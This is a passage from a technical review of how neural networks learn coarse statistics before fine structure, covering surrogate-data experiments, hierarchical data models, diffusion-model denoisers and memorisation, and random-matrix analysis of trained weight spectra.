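Training on a surrogate shows what a network could achieve with low-order statistics, but a network trained on real photographs might reach the same accuracy in another way. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones. If a network relies on means and covariances, it should still classify surrogates that preserve only those statistics. It should also change its answer for images of one class after the smallest edits that give them the mean and covariance of another.

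Both effects appeared early in training. After 1,024 of 65,536 training steps on CIFAR-10, one family of networks assigned over 40 per cent of the edited images to the class whose statistics the images had been given. Random guessing would give 10 per cent, and a network that ignored the edit should score even lower. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on surrogates that preserved only first-order statistics than on those that also preserved covariances.

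Later in training, accuracy on the surrogates fell, often below chance. The networks had come to depend on structure that the surrogates lack, though they may still have kept the low-order information. Network size had little effect on these curves.

### The same order in text

For text, the simplest statistics are the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words) and of adjacent pairs. Belrose and colleagues proved that these frequencies correspond exactly to the moments (means, covariances and so on) of the vectors that encode the tokens. They also tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, on random text that matched real text in its single-token or pair frequencies. The loss reached a low point between 64 and 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,024 and then fell again.

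That second fall probably has a different cause. Late in training, the largest model's loss decreased from the start of a passage to its end, which suggests that the model was inferring the random text's statistics from the earlier part of the passage. Good performance on a surrogate is therefore clear evidence of reliance on coarse statistics only when it occurs early in training.

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) went beyond short runs of tokens. They built simplified transformers whose depth fixes how many tokens can interact at once: 3 with two layers, 9 with four and 33 with six. They trained these on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, then used them to produce surrogate texts. The three-token version includes phrases such as "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

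A standard transformer trained on the real stories did about equally well on all the surrogates until roughly step 6,000. It stopped improving on the three-token text after about 10,000 steps and on the nine-token text after about 30,000, but was still improving on the 33-token text at 100,000. A small GPT-style model, which predicts the next token, showed the same sequence. Rende and colleagues made each surrogate by repeatedly altering real test passages, and they could not rule out that some of the original correlations survived.

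More recent work has looked inside the models for this order of learning. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, reports that Chang and Bergen found in 2025 that language models form a subnetwork early in training that predicts each token from the one before it.

### Why higher orders take longer

*Position* also raises the alternative explanation that networks might simply favour common patterns, which might be mostly low-order because of nature or the way people collect data. Frequency does matter for some kinds of learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that language models learn facts after a long plateau, which depends on how often different people and things appear in the data.

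Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, however. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) studied artificial data with d input values and two hidden directions. The data vary more along the first direction than elsewhere, which shows up in the covariance. They have ordinary variance along the second but a non-Gaussian shape, which is visible only in statistics of fourth order and above. Every example contains both signals, so neither is rare. A simple denoiser, a network that removes added noise, needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d to find the first direction and at least about d³ to find the second. With d = 100, that is roughly a hundred examples for the first and at least a million for the second, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

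The gap disappears when the two signals are correlated. The network can then learn the fourth-order direction from a number of examples proportional to d as well, because learning the covariance moves it towards that direction. This resembles the staircase function, where learning one term makes the next one easier to learn.

Something similar happens with natural images. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). If the statistics are the same everywhere in the frame, the amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations, and the phases affect only higher-order correlations. Edges depend on the phases because they form where many waves line up.

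Ricci and colleagues trained a two-layer network to distinguish small patches of cotton from patches of lace. They tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. At first the network did equally well on both, so it was using only the amplitudes. As it began to use the phases, it did worse on the swapped patches than on the ordinary ones.

They also proved that phases can be very hard to learn. If all waves are equally strong on average and the classes differ only in one phase, a single neuron needs on the order of d³ examples. For patches of 16 × 16 pixels, that would be about 17 million, far more than real networks seem to need. The difference is that in natural images, slow waves are much stronger than fast ones.

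To test this explanation, Ricci and colleagues trained networks on two altered versions of the textures. In one, they set every amplitude to 1, and learning began much later. In the other, they gave both classes the natural amplitudes of just one class, so the amplitudes contained no information about the class. The networks still learned from the phases much sooner than when every amplitude was 1. A ResNet18 trained on ten broad categories of ImageNet photographs behaved the same way.

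A rough calculation shows how extra variance in the relevant wave could speed up learning. A randomly initialised neuron has an overlap of about 1/√d with that wave. A fourth-order signal depends on the fourth power of the overlap, 1/d², which is about 1/65,000 for d = 256. If the wave has a variance of about √d instead of 1, the signal becomes d times stronger, or about 1/256, which matches a second-order signal without the extra variance. Ricci and colleagues derive the main equations for this speed-up but conjecture its consequences for training.

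These results support the claim that networks learn coarse structure first, but not the idea that coarse and fine structure are independent. Coarse structure can speed up the learning of fine structure even when the coarse structure is useless for the task.

### Is the coarse structure enough?

On CIFAR-10, networks learn means and covariances first but get most of their final accuracy from higher-order statistics. The Gaussian surrogates do not look like aeroplanes or dogs, and training on them matches training on the real images for only about 50 steps. Even training on the realistic images of CIFAR-5m leaves a gap. Refinetti and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a ResNet18 reached 95 per cent on CIFAR-10 when trained on the real images and 89 per cent when trained on CIFAR-5m.

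So if the coarse part consists of means and covariances, the sufficiency claim fails for these photographs. It comes much closer to holding on MNIST, where Belrose and colleagues found that the surrogate digits were clearly recognisable and that accuracy on them hardly fell late in training. The results also depend on the network. A two-layer network was more accurate on real photographs after training on the Gaussian surrogate than after training on images from the generative networks, while the reverse was true of a convolutional network. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that precise means and covariances matter more to the simpler network.

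The phases are decisive for human vision. When Ricci and colleagues combined the amplitudes of a snake photograph with the phases of a bird photograph, the result looked like a noisy picture of the bird.

Natural images also stay non-Gaussian under coarse-graining. Batterman and Woodward's *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* discusses photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Ruderman and Bialek took in a New Jersey park. Ruderman and Bialek averaged the contrast over square blocks of up to 32 pixels on a side and rescaled the results to the same variance. The distribution kept the same non-Gaussian shape at every block size, whereas averages of independent pixels would have approached a Gaussian. Ruderman traced the scaling of correlations in such images to objects, which appear at all sizes and block one another from view. Two pixels on the same object tend to be alike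 however far apart they are.

Batterman and Woodward argue that networks need higher-order correlations to classify images. Their own evidence comes from MNIST, where they found that three-pixel correlations begin to separate sevens from fours. These correlations therefore contain information about the digit, but MNIST is a weak test of whether a network needs it, because the means and covariances already contain so much.

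The amount of data also affects how much detail is worth learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner to someone who has to write down a rule and then correct its mistakes in as few bits as possible. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to write and is right 90 per cent of the time, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and is right 99 per cent of the time. Correcting mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per example with the simple rule and 0.08 with the complex one, so the complex rule needs fewer bits in total after about 2,300 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the same order as ideal compressors. Switching to a complex feature is not always an improvement, since it may be a cue that fails in new surroundings.

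### Data with a built-in hierarchy

"Coarse" can also mean high-level. In a photograph of a dog, the high-level fact is that it shows a dog, and the edges and patches of fur are low-level details. Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues designed the random hierarchy model to study how networks learn data of this kind. It generates each input from its class by applying randomly chosen rules, level by level. Here is an example with two levels:

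| Symbol | Can become |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | XY or ZX |
| Class 2 | YX or ZZ |
| X | ab or ca |
| Y | bb or ac |
| Z | cc or ba |

A class 1 input could be abbb (from XY) or ccca (from ZX). The pairs ab and ca are synonyms, so swapping one for the other never changes the class.

A learner can discover the synonyms without knowing the hidden symbols. Every input that starts with ab or ca belongs to class 1, and every input that starts with bb or ac belongs to class 2. Inputs that start with cc or ba are split equally between the two classes. The learner can group pairs that have the same relation to the class, which recovers X, Y and Z and leaves only four combinations to learn.

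Cagnetta and Wyart's group found that deep networks need about n · m^L examples to learn data with n classes, m synonyms per symbol and L levels. At roughly this number, the correlation between a low-level group of symbols and the class rises above sampling noise. Each extra level weakens the correlation and so multiplies the number of examples needed by m. For 10 classes, 8 synonyms and 3 levels, with each symbol expanding into a pair at each level, the formula gives 5,120 examples, although the rules can produce about 21 million inputs. A network with a single hidden layer needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with input length.

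In this model the choice between synonyms is irrelevant detail, much like the fine variables that renormalisation removes. But the network has to learn which details are interchangeable before it can use the high-level rule. Rende and colleagues summarise a related result for transformers trained on text from artificial grammars, in which larger training sets let the transformers learn correlations over longer distances and so reach higher levels of the hierarchy. The networks learn high-level structure last here, so the claim that they learn coarse structure first holds for low-order or short-range statistics but not for every meaning of "coarse".

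### Clusters of every size

Brill's percolation model gives the data both a hierarchy and a geometry. Percolation theory studies the clusters that form when points are linked at random. With few links, all the clusters are small, and with many, one giant cluster forms. At the critical point in between, clusters of every size occur, and their sizes follow a power law. In high dimensions, a cluster ten times larger is about 300 times rarer.

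The model places such clusters in a high-dimensional space, where each point is one input. The clusters are tree-like, so they divide into large subtrees, then smaller ones, and eventually single points. Hidden variables attached to this hierarchy determine each input's correct output. Physicists already know the critical exponents, so nobody has to tune them to make the data resemble a real dataset.

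In 2026 the research group PIRAMID trained a network on these data, then used linear regressions, called linear probes, to predict the hidden variables from either the network's internal activity or the raw inputs. The probes worked better on the internal activity. This advantage was smaller for larger subtrees, which fits the idea that the coarse levels are already visible in the geometry of the inputs, while the fine ones take more processing by the network to extract.

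The experiment examined a trained network, so it does not show which levels the network learned first. A linear probe can also find information that the network never uses. PIRAMID plans to check whether the network uses what the probe finds by intervening on the network's activity.

### Building features in stages

A fixed kernel cannot explain how a network gets from synonyms to classes, because its idea of a simple pattern never changes. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues propose a mechanism in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026). They consider a network with tiny starting weights whose layers train one after another. Let z be the list of inputs to a layer and y the correct answer. Early in training, the weights w of each neuron change at a rate proportional to

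c₀ · (average of y z) + c₁ · C w,  with C = average of y z zᵀ

where c₀ and c₁ are constants for that neuron. The matrix C records how strongly each product of two inputs correlates with the answer. Repeated multiplication by C makes its leading eigenvectors grow fastest, so the neurons soon respond mainly to a few directions. Neural low-degree filtering replaces training with this selection step:

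1. Calculate the average of y z and the matrix C from the training examples.
2. Keep the direction of the average and the eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign, and discard the rest.
3. Pass the kept directions through a layer of random neurons, and use their outputs as the next z.

After the last repetition, a linear regression on the outputs gives the prediction.

Suppose there are 100 inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and the answer is y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄. The only nonzero entries of C are those for the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4), so the filter keeps four directions and drops the other 96. The random neurons then compute nonlinear functions of what remains, including x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. The fourth-order term is the product of these two, so it is second-order at the next stage. If the answer were x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone, C would be zero and the filter would have no directions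 to keep.

With a finite training set, sampling noise gives C many spurious eigenvalues. The genuine eigenvalues in this example have size 1. With 5,000 examples, the spurious ones reach only about 0.5, so the genuine ones stand out, but with 200 examples the spurious ones exceed 3 and hide them. A feature can therefore appear quite suddenly as the data increase. Dandi and colleagues predicted how many examples separate features would need in the task of distinguishing CIFAR-10 animals from vehicles, and the features appeared at about those numbers.

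In an artificial hierarchy, learning in stages requires far less data. Suppose 10 hidden features are each quadratic in 100 inputs, and the answer is quadratic in those features. A learner that treats the answer as a single fourth-degree function of the inputs needs on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, examples. A learner that finds the hidden features first needs on the order of 100,000 examples to do so, and then only has to learn a function of 10 variables.

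At each stage, the filter selects a feature φ whose square correlates strongly with the answer, while limiting the sum of aᵢ²/λᵢ. Here aᵢ is the amount of eigenmode i in φ, and λᵢ is that mode's eigenvalue under the current kernel. As in kernel regression, patterns with large eigenvalues add less to this sum for the same amplitude. But each stage creates a new kernel, so a pattern that is fine detail at one stage can become coarse at the next.

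On the animals-and-vehicles task, filtering matched or beat gradient descent when there were few examples or few training steps. When Dandi and colleagues trained a network one layer at a time, each layer moved towards the directions the filter had selected. Ordinary training updates all layers together and continues long after this early phase, so filtering explains how features can first appear but not how a fully trained network uses them.

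## What do diffusion models show about denoising and generalisation?

Diffusion models, which power most image generators, start from pure noise and remove it a little at a time. They suit coarse-to-fine theories because noise hides fine patterns before coarse ones. They are also unusually easy to test, because the best possible denoiser for any finite set of training images has an exact formula, and researchers can measure how far a trained network departs from it.

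### Adding noise and taking it away

Training adds independent Gaussian noise to each pixel of a clean image y. The noise level σ is the standard deviation, and s = σ² is the variance. The network takes the noisy image x and produces an estimate D(x, σ) of the clean one, and training minimises the average squared error |D(x, σ) − y|². Many clean images could have led to the same noisy one, so the best estimate is their average, weighted by how probable each is given x.

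To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and repeatedly lowers the noise level from σ to a smaller σ′:

new x = D(x, σ) + (σ′/σ) · (x − D(x, σ))

Halving the noise level moves the image halfway towards the current estimate, and the network then makes a new estimate from the less noisy image. In a common set-up, pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the noise level falls from 80 to 0.002. At 80, the input contains almost no information, so the first estimate is close to the average training image.

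Many papers describe the same network by its score, (D(x, σ) − x)/σ², which points towards more probable noisy images. The score and the denoiser can each be computed from the other.

### The best linear denoiser

Suppose the clean images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. They then vary independently along a set of principal directions, each with its own variance v. A linear denoiser multiplies the noisy value in each direction by a number w, and its expected squared error there is

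(1 − w)² v + w² s

The first term is the part of the image it removes by mistake, and the second is the noise it lets through. The sum is smallest when w = v/(v + s). With noise variance s = 1, this gives:

| Variance v of the direction | Fraction kept | Share of the variance not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 99% |

The best denoiser for Gaussian data is linear and depends only on the data's mean and covariance. Li, Dai and Qu prove in *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure* that the same formula gives the best linear denoiser for other data.

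The fraction has the same form as the learnability λ/(λ + κ) in kernel regression, with the noise variance replacing the effective ridge κ. In diffusion models, the cutoff between coarse and fine patterns falls as generation proceeds, rather than as P grows, as in kernel regression.

Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, solved the whole generation process for this denoiser. In a direction with variance v, the estimate has reached a fraction √(v/(v + s)) of its final size when the noise variance is s. The direction with variance 100 is 71 per cent complete at a noise level (√s) of 10, and the one with variance 0.01 reaches 71 per cent only at 0.1. Natural images have most of their variance in slow waves, so the layout appears first and the texture last. In photographs of faces, head orientation and background appear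 before glasses and hair texture because they vary more. The solution also explains why disturbing an image early in generation changes its layout, while disturbing it late changes only details.

### How far noise level resembles a renormalisation scale

Greenspan and colleagues consider diffusion a prime example of renormalisation that a network learns implicitly, with the noise level as the scale. They say the parallel is not exact, because diffusion adds noise to samples and removes it, whereas renormalisation tracks how a system's interactions change with scale.

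Another difference is that the coarse-to-fine order comes from the data, not the noise. Ordinary diffusion adds independent noise to every pixel, so all waves receive equal noise, and the fast ones disappear first only because they are weaker. If all the waves in a set of images were equally strong, they would disappear together. For this reason, *Bayesian Renormalization* (2023) objects that plain diffusion lacks a meaningful notion of scale.

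In *Renormalizing Diffusion Models*, Cotler and Rezchikov (2023) show that the usual renormalisation schemes are diffusion processes that couple neighbouring pixels. In one scheme, each pixel drifts towards the average of its neighbours while receiving noise. A wave half as long fades four times as fast, so noise replaces the shorter waves first, whatever the data. A network that learns to reverse this process generates the longer waves first. They suspect that many existing generators that work from low to high resolution are renormalisation schemes in this sense.

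*Multiscale Geometry of Images and Physics with Score Diffusion*, a set of slides by Cuvelle-Magar, Guth and colleagues, contrasts renormalisation, which moves a probability distribution along scales, with score diffusion, which moves it along noise variance. Their method repeatedly splits a picture into a half-resolution copy and the details that the copy lacks. The generator produces the smallest copy first, then adds the details level by level, each conditional on the coarser picture. For physical fields such as turbulence, models with 500 parameters reproduced third- and fourth-order statistics, whereas the networks the group trained on small photographs had about 7 million parameters.

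The details at different levels are almost uncorrelated but far from independent. An edge produces large details in the same place at every level, so their sizes are strongly correlated, though their signs are not. A coarse description that treated the finer levels as independent noise of constant size would therefore lose the edges.

Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, use the rescaling argument from physics to find out which parts of a denoiser matter early in generation. They study convolutional networks, which apply the same local rule at every position. Such a rule can be written as a sum of terms in the pixel values φ and their spatial derivatives. When they stretch all distances and rescale φ as the central limit theorem requires, only two terms survive in a two-dimensional image:

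rate of change of φ = g₃ ∇²φ + g₇ φ³

The first term spreads correlations between pixels as heat spreads through metal. A term with four derivatives would shrink by a factor of four each time the length scale doubled, so it is irrelevant in the renormalisation sense. At this stage, the training data affect long-distance behaviour only through the numbers g₃ and g₇, which is an example of separation of scales. Neogi and Iqbal report that the information shared by two distant pixels grew as the theory predicts, both for a toy grid of +1s and −1s and for MNIST. However, the derivation assumes that swapping light and dark leaves the data unchanged, which isn't true of handwritten digits. Without that assumption, a φ² term would appear and double in strength each time the length scale doubled.

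### The exact optimum is a copying machine

For training images y₁ to y_P, the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss is

D(x, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ,  with wᵢ proportional to exp(−|x − yᵢ|² / 2σ²)

This is a weighted average of the training images in which closer images count for more. Suppose there are two training images, at squared distances of 100 and 110 from x. Their weights are 51 and 49 per cent at a noise level of 10, and 99.3 and 0.7 per cent at a noise level of 1. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that moving towards a training image increases that image's weight, which in turn moves the sample closer to it. Generation with this denoiser always ends at an exact copy of a training image.

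Whenever a diffusion model generates something new, its network has not reached the optimum of its training loss. Classifiers are different, since those that Zhang and colleagues trained could memorise false labels and still generalise. Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model cannot both memorise and generalise, since one that has fully memorised its training set can only generate copies. They want researchers to study what a model learns before it starts memorising, instead of only asking why it doesn't memorise.

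### Two networks, no shared images

The best-known evidence that diffusion models generalise comes from Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They removed near-duplicates from a set of 80×80-pixel photographs of faces, then trained pairs of networks, each with 7.6 million weights, so that the two networks in a pair shared no training images. They then started both networks from the same random noise.

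With up to 100 training images, each of the two networks reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, the results looked like distorted training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble any image in either set, and the training and test errors matched at every noise level. Photographs of bedrooms gave similar results.

Comparing the two networks is a stricter test than comparing training and test errors, because it shows that the learned function hardly depends on which images the network was trained on. It doesn't show that the function is correct, since both networks could make the same error. The agreement was also imperfect, as the two networks sometimes followed the same path until about the middle of generation and then produced different faces.

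Li and colleagues propose a simpler reason for the agreement. Two large sets of faces have nearly the same mean and covariance, so their linear denoisers are nearly the same. A linear denoiser built from 1,094 faces generated almost the same images as one built from 35,000. If they are right, a thousand images already contain much of what the networks have in common, and the tens of thousands of others mainly prevent memorising. As evidence, they show that when a network trained on 1,094 images was made smaller or its training was stopped early, it generated faces much like those from a network trained on 35,000, though of lower quality.

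### How close trained denoisers come to the linear one

A trained denoiser can match the linear denoiser at some noise levels for uninteresting reasons. Suppose each image is a single pixel, equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The pixel's variance is 1, so the linear denoiser returns x/(1 + s), while the best denoiser returns tanh(x/s).

| Noise variance s | Noisy value x | Linear denoiser | Best denoiser |
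|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 0.0001 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The linear denoiser and the best denoiser agree at high noise, because neither can determine much about the original value, and at low noise, because there is little noise to remove. They differ at intermediate noise, where the best denoiser settles on +1 or −1. Samples generated with the linear denoiser would follow a bell curve instead of being +1s and −1s.

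Li and colleagues found the same three ranges in a network trained on 70,000 faces. For noise levels between 20 and 80, the typical difference per pixel between the network's output and the linear denoiser's was below 0.05. But the copying denoiser's output was about as close to the network's, so agreement in this range is not evidence of generalisation. The difference from the linear denoiser was also below 0.05 for noise levels between 0.002 and 0.1. But at a level of 0.02, a denoiser that returned its input unchanged would be wrong by only 0.02, so a difference below 0.05 is almost guaranteed for much of this range.

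Most of the recognisable content appears at noise levels between 0.1 and 20. In this range the network was clearly nonlinear, although it was closer to the linear denoiser than to the copying one. Li and colleagues also fitted the best linear approximation to the network, and it nearly matched the linear denoiser calculated from the mean and covariance. The linear part of the network's behaviour is therefore nearly what a Gaussian model of the data would give, but a substantial nonlinear part remains.

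Wang and Vastola compared scores instead of outputs, using public models trained on images from CIFAR-10 and images of faces and animals. Above a noise level of 1.08, the linear formula accounted for more than 99 per cent of the squared size of the network's score. This figure is less impressive at high noise, because the score is almost entirely noise. At a noise level of 80, a denoiser that always returned a blank grey image would account for about 99.98 per cent.

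Their comparison of whole generation paths is more convincing. Starting from the same noise, the linear solution stayed close to the network's path until the noise level fell to about 1.9 for CIFAR-10 and 4.4 for faces and animals. The copying denoiser left the path earlier, at a level of about 15, and ended up much further away. Wang and Vastola then used the linear formula, which needs only the mean and covariance of the data, to skip the first 15 to 30 per cent of the sampling steps. The network did the remaining steps, and the images were still of high quality.

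### Generalising first, memorising later

Whether a diffusion model generalises or memorises depends on training time as well as the amount of data. When Li and colleagues trained a large network on only 1,094 faces, it moved towards the linear denoiser for about the first 840 epochs and generated new faces. It then moved away as it began to memorise. Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) identified one time at which a model starts to generalise and a later time at which it starts to memorise. The later time grows in proportion to the number of training images P, so a larger training set delays memorising.

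Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, calculated the sequence for very wide networks in the Gaussian limit, where training is kernel regression. In their theory P grows in proportion to the number of input values d, and there is a separate network for each noise level. Training then passes through three phases:

1. After a time of order d, the denoiser is approximately linear. It has learned the strongest directions of the covariance first, and its test error reaches its lowest point.
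2. After a time that grows as a higher power of d, the training error vanishes. The network fits each training image with a narrow bump that has no effect elsewhere. On new images, it has forgotten the covariance and returns roughly the average image.
3. After a time longer than any power of d, the network becomes the copying denoiser.

The test error doubles from the second phase to the third because returning the average image gives an error equal to the variance of the data, while returning an unrelated training image gives twice that. In the second phase the network has overfitted completely without copying anything, so a training error near zero does not prove that a diffusion model has memorised its data.

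Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues also proved that images generated in the first phase, and early in the second, follow a Gaussian distribution. The kernel can in principle represent any function, but when P is proportional to d it learns only the mean and covariance. The theory therefore cannot fully describe real diffusion models, whose images are far from Gaussian. These models must learn features, or benefit from an architecture such as a convolutional network, which the theory leaves out.

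Networks may also fail to copy their training images exactly for other reasons. During training, the target for each noisy image is the one clean image it came from, not the weighted average that the best denoiser would return. Vastola (*Generalization through variance*, 2025) calculates that the randomness of these targets makes models fill in the gaps between training examples.

### What the mean and covariance leave out

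Diffusion models add Gaussian noise by design, so this noise is not evidence that the residual of a coarse description is Gaussian. The relevant residual is what the linear denoiser gets wrong, which in images includes edges and recognisable objects. Li and colleagues found that linear denoisers produce lower-quality images than the networks do, especially for varied collections such as CIFAR-10, and they conclude that Gaussian structure "only partially explains" generalisation. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) demonstrates the problem with two datasets of points on a plane. One had two clusters and the other had three, with the same mean and covariance, and a linear denoiser generated the same single blob for both.

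A linear denoiser also cannot select one of several possibilities. Suppose 1,000 pixels are all +1 in one class of images and all −1 in another. Averaging them reduces the noise variance a thousandfold, so the class can be identified until s is about 1,000, whereas the sign of an independent pixel is lost at about s = 1. If someone adds moderate noise to an image and then removes it, the details should change but the class should stay the same. Above some noise level, the class can change too. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2025) studied this threshold in image models and used the random hierarchy model to explain it.

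Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined the nonlinear part directly. Near any noisy image, their networks behave like a linear denoiser that keeps some patterns and shrinks others, but the patterns depend on the image. They are waves that run along its contours and fill its smooth regions, and those that oscillate faster are shrunk more. This adaptation helps because the smallest possible error is s times the sum of the fractions kept, so a denoiser does best if it can represent each image with few patterns. On artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, the networks' error fell with the noise at the best rate any denoiser can achieve.

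Other artificial images showed that networks are biased towards such waves even when they don't help. Pictures of a disc that differ only in the disc's position, size and brightness and in the background's brightness have five degrees of freedom, so at low noise an ideal denoiser keeps five patterns. The networks kept additional waves, and more of them as the noise fell. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way, the networks did much worse. Shuffling doesn't change the error of the linear denoiser, which uses only means and covariances, so the networks also rely on neighbouring pixels being related.

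Kamb and Ganguli built a theory on this reliance. They calculated the best denoiser that applies the same rule at every position and whose output at each pixel depends only on the patch around it. The result resembles the copying formula, except that it compares the patch around each pixel with every patch in the training set. Different parts of a picture can therefore be copied from different training images. If each of ten regions could be copied independently from any of 1,000 images, there would be 10³⁰ combinations, though the actual number is smaller because overlapping patches have to agree.

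The theory has one fitted quantity, the patch size at each noise level, which shrinks as the noise falls. On four image collections, the theory predicted the individual pictures that trained convolutional networks generated from given noise, with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match). Because r² gives most weight to the strongest patterns, it is a weaker test of fine texture. The theory also explains why such models draw people with the wrong number of limbs. By the time the details form, the patches are too small to include the whole body.

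In this account, the network generalises because it does not preserve which distant parts of an image belong together. It keeps the fine detail within each patch, copied from the training images, rather than discarding it as noise. The Gaussian part can still explain the early steps, when patches are large and the picture is mostly layout and colour. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) independently attributes a significant part of generalisation to denoising patches and combining them.

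The patch theory is less accurate for networks with attention, which can connect distant parts of an image. Its median r² for such networks on CIFAR-10 was about 0.77, and Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention assembles the patches into coherent objects. The adaptive waves may also be specific to convolutional networks. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports further evidence for the waves in convolutional networks, but also reports that diffusion transformers, which are built around attention, do not appear to share them.

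## Do trained weights split into a coarse signal and fine noise?

Kernel eigenmodes and linear denoisers depend on data, but one can split a network's weights into large and small components without any data. Random matrix theory predicts what those components would look like if the weights were pure noise, which gives a baseline for judging what training has changed.

### What pure noise looks like

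The weights between two layers form a matrix W, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple components:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Component i multiplies the part of the input along the direction vᵢ by the singular value sᵢ and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. The directions vᵢ are at right angles to one another, and so are the uᵢ. By convention, the components are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest. The first k then give the closest approximation to W possible with k components.

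If the entries of a large matrix are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. For m rows and n columns, they lie between

σ · |√m − √n|  and  σ · (√m + √n)

For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and σ = 0.02, the lower edge is 0 and the upper edge is 0.02 × (√4,096 + √4,096) = 0.02 × (64 + 64) = 2.56. With 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, the range is 0.64 to 1.92.

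In the simplest coarse-to-fine account of weights, W is the sum of a few strong components created by training and a random matrix. The few singular values above the upper edge are the signal, and the rest, called the bulk, are noise. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) uses this model to decide how much of a network to prune, but treats it as a modelling device rather than a fact about trained networks.

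Even if the model were exactly right, the bulk could hide some signal. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a threshold that a signal must pass before it separates from the bulk. In the square example, the threshold is a strength of 1.28, half the upper edge. Adding a signal of strength 2 to the noise produces a singular value of about 2.82, just outside the bulk, while adding one of strength 1.2 produces no outlier.

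### Spectra of trained matrices

Some trained matrices fit this account well. GPT-2's embedding matrix, which turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, has about 10 to 30 singular values clearly separate from the bulk, according to *How Does Attention Help?* (2026). The bulk closely follows a generalised Marchenko–Pastur curve. This version lets the noise be stronger in some directions than others, so it is easier to fit than the original curve.

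In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) examined the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B. The query matrices, which help determine which other words a model attends to, had some singular values far outside the range predicted for a random matrix. The singular values of the attention-output matrices stayed much closer to that range. The outliers' directions tended to match the main directions in which the layer's inputs varied, which suggests that training produced them.

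Some matrices also had outliers among their smallest singular values. The bulk of a random non-square matrix's singular values has a lower edge above zero, so training can move a direction out of the bulk by shrinking its singular value. A small singular value can therefore be a sign of learning.

Underestimating the noise in a weight matrix makes the count of outliers too high. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, found an average of 1,519 outliers among the 4,096 singular values of each query matrix in Llama-2-7B. They estimated the noise level by treating the median squared singular value as the midpoint of the bulk. In a random square matrix the median is much lower than the midpoint, so their estimate of the bulk's upper edge is too low. The same method would count about 1,290 outliers in a matrix of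 pure noise of the same size, so noise alone would produce most of the reported count.

### Removing components

A more direct approach is to delete some components and test the model. The table shows results for several language models. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems, CounterFact tests factual knowledge, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Model | Components removed | Test | Before | After |
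|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | largest 1% in the query and key matrices of nine layers | GSM8K | 57.8 | 32.7 |
| Mistral-7B | all above the estimated edge, in attention | MMLU | 62.7 | 26.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | as many below the edge as lie above it, in attention | MMLU | 45.8 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | about 219 per layer below the edge, in the value matrices | MMLU | 66.0 | 25.4 |
| GPT-J | the smaller components of one feedforward matrix | CounterFact | 13.1 | 24.0 |

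The first row comes from *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Shihab, Akhter and colleagues, 2026). Deleting matched random directions in the same study lowered the score by only 2.6 points, so the largest components clearly matter. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports the same contrast for added noise, which sharply reduced general ability when it affected the dominant components but barely reduced it when it affected the weakest.

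The next three rows, from Dewage and colleagues, show that the bulk matters too. Removing bulk components eliminated more than half of Llama-2-7B's margin over guessing and nearly all of Llama-3-8B's. The value matrices in Llama-3-8B, which carry the content that attention passes on, have few outliers, so the bulk must contain much of what they learned.

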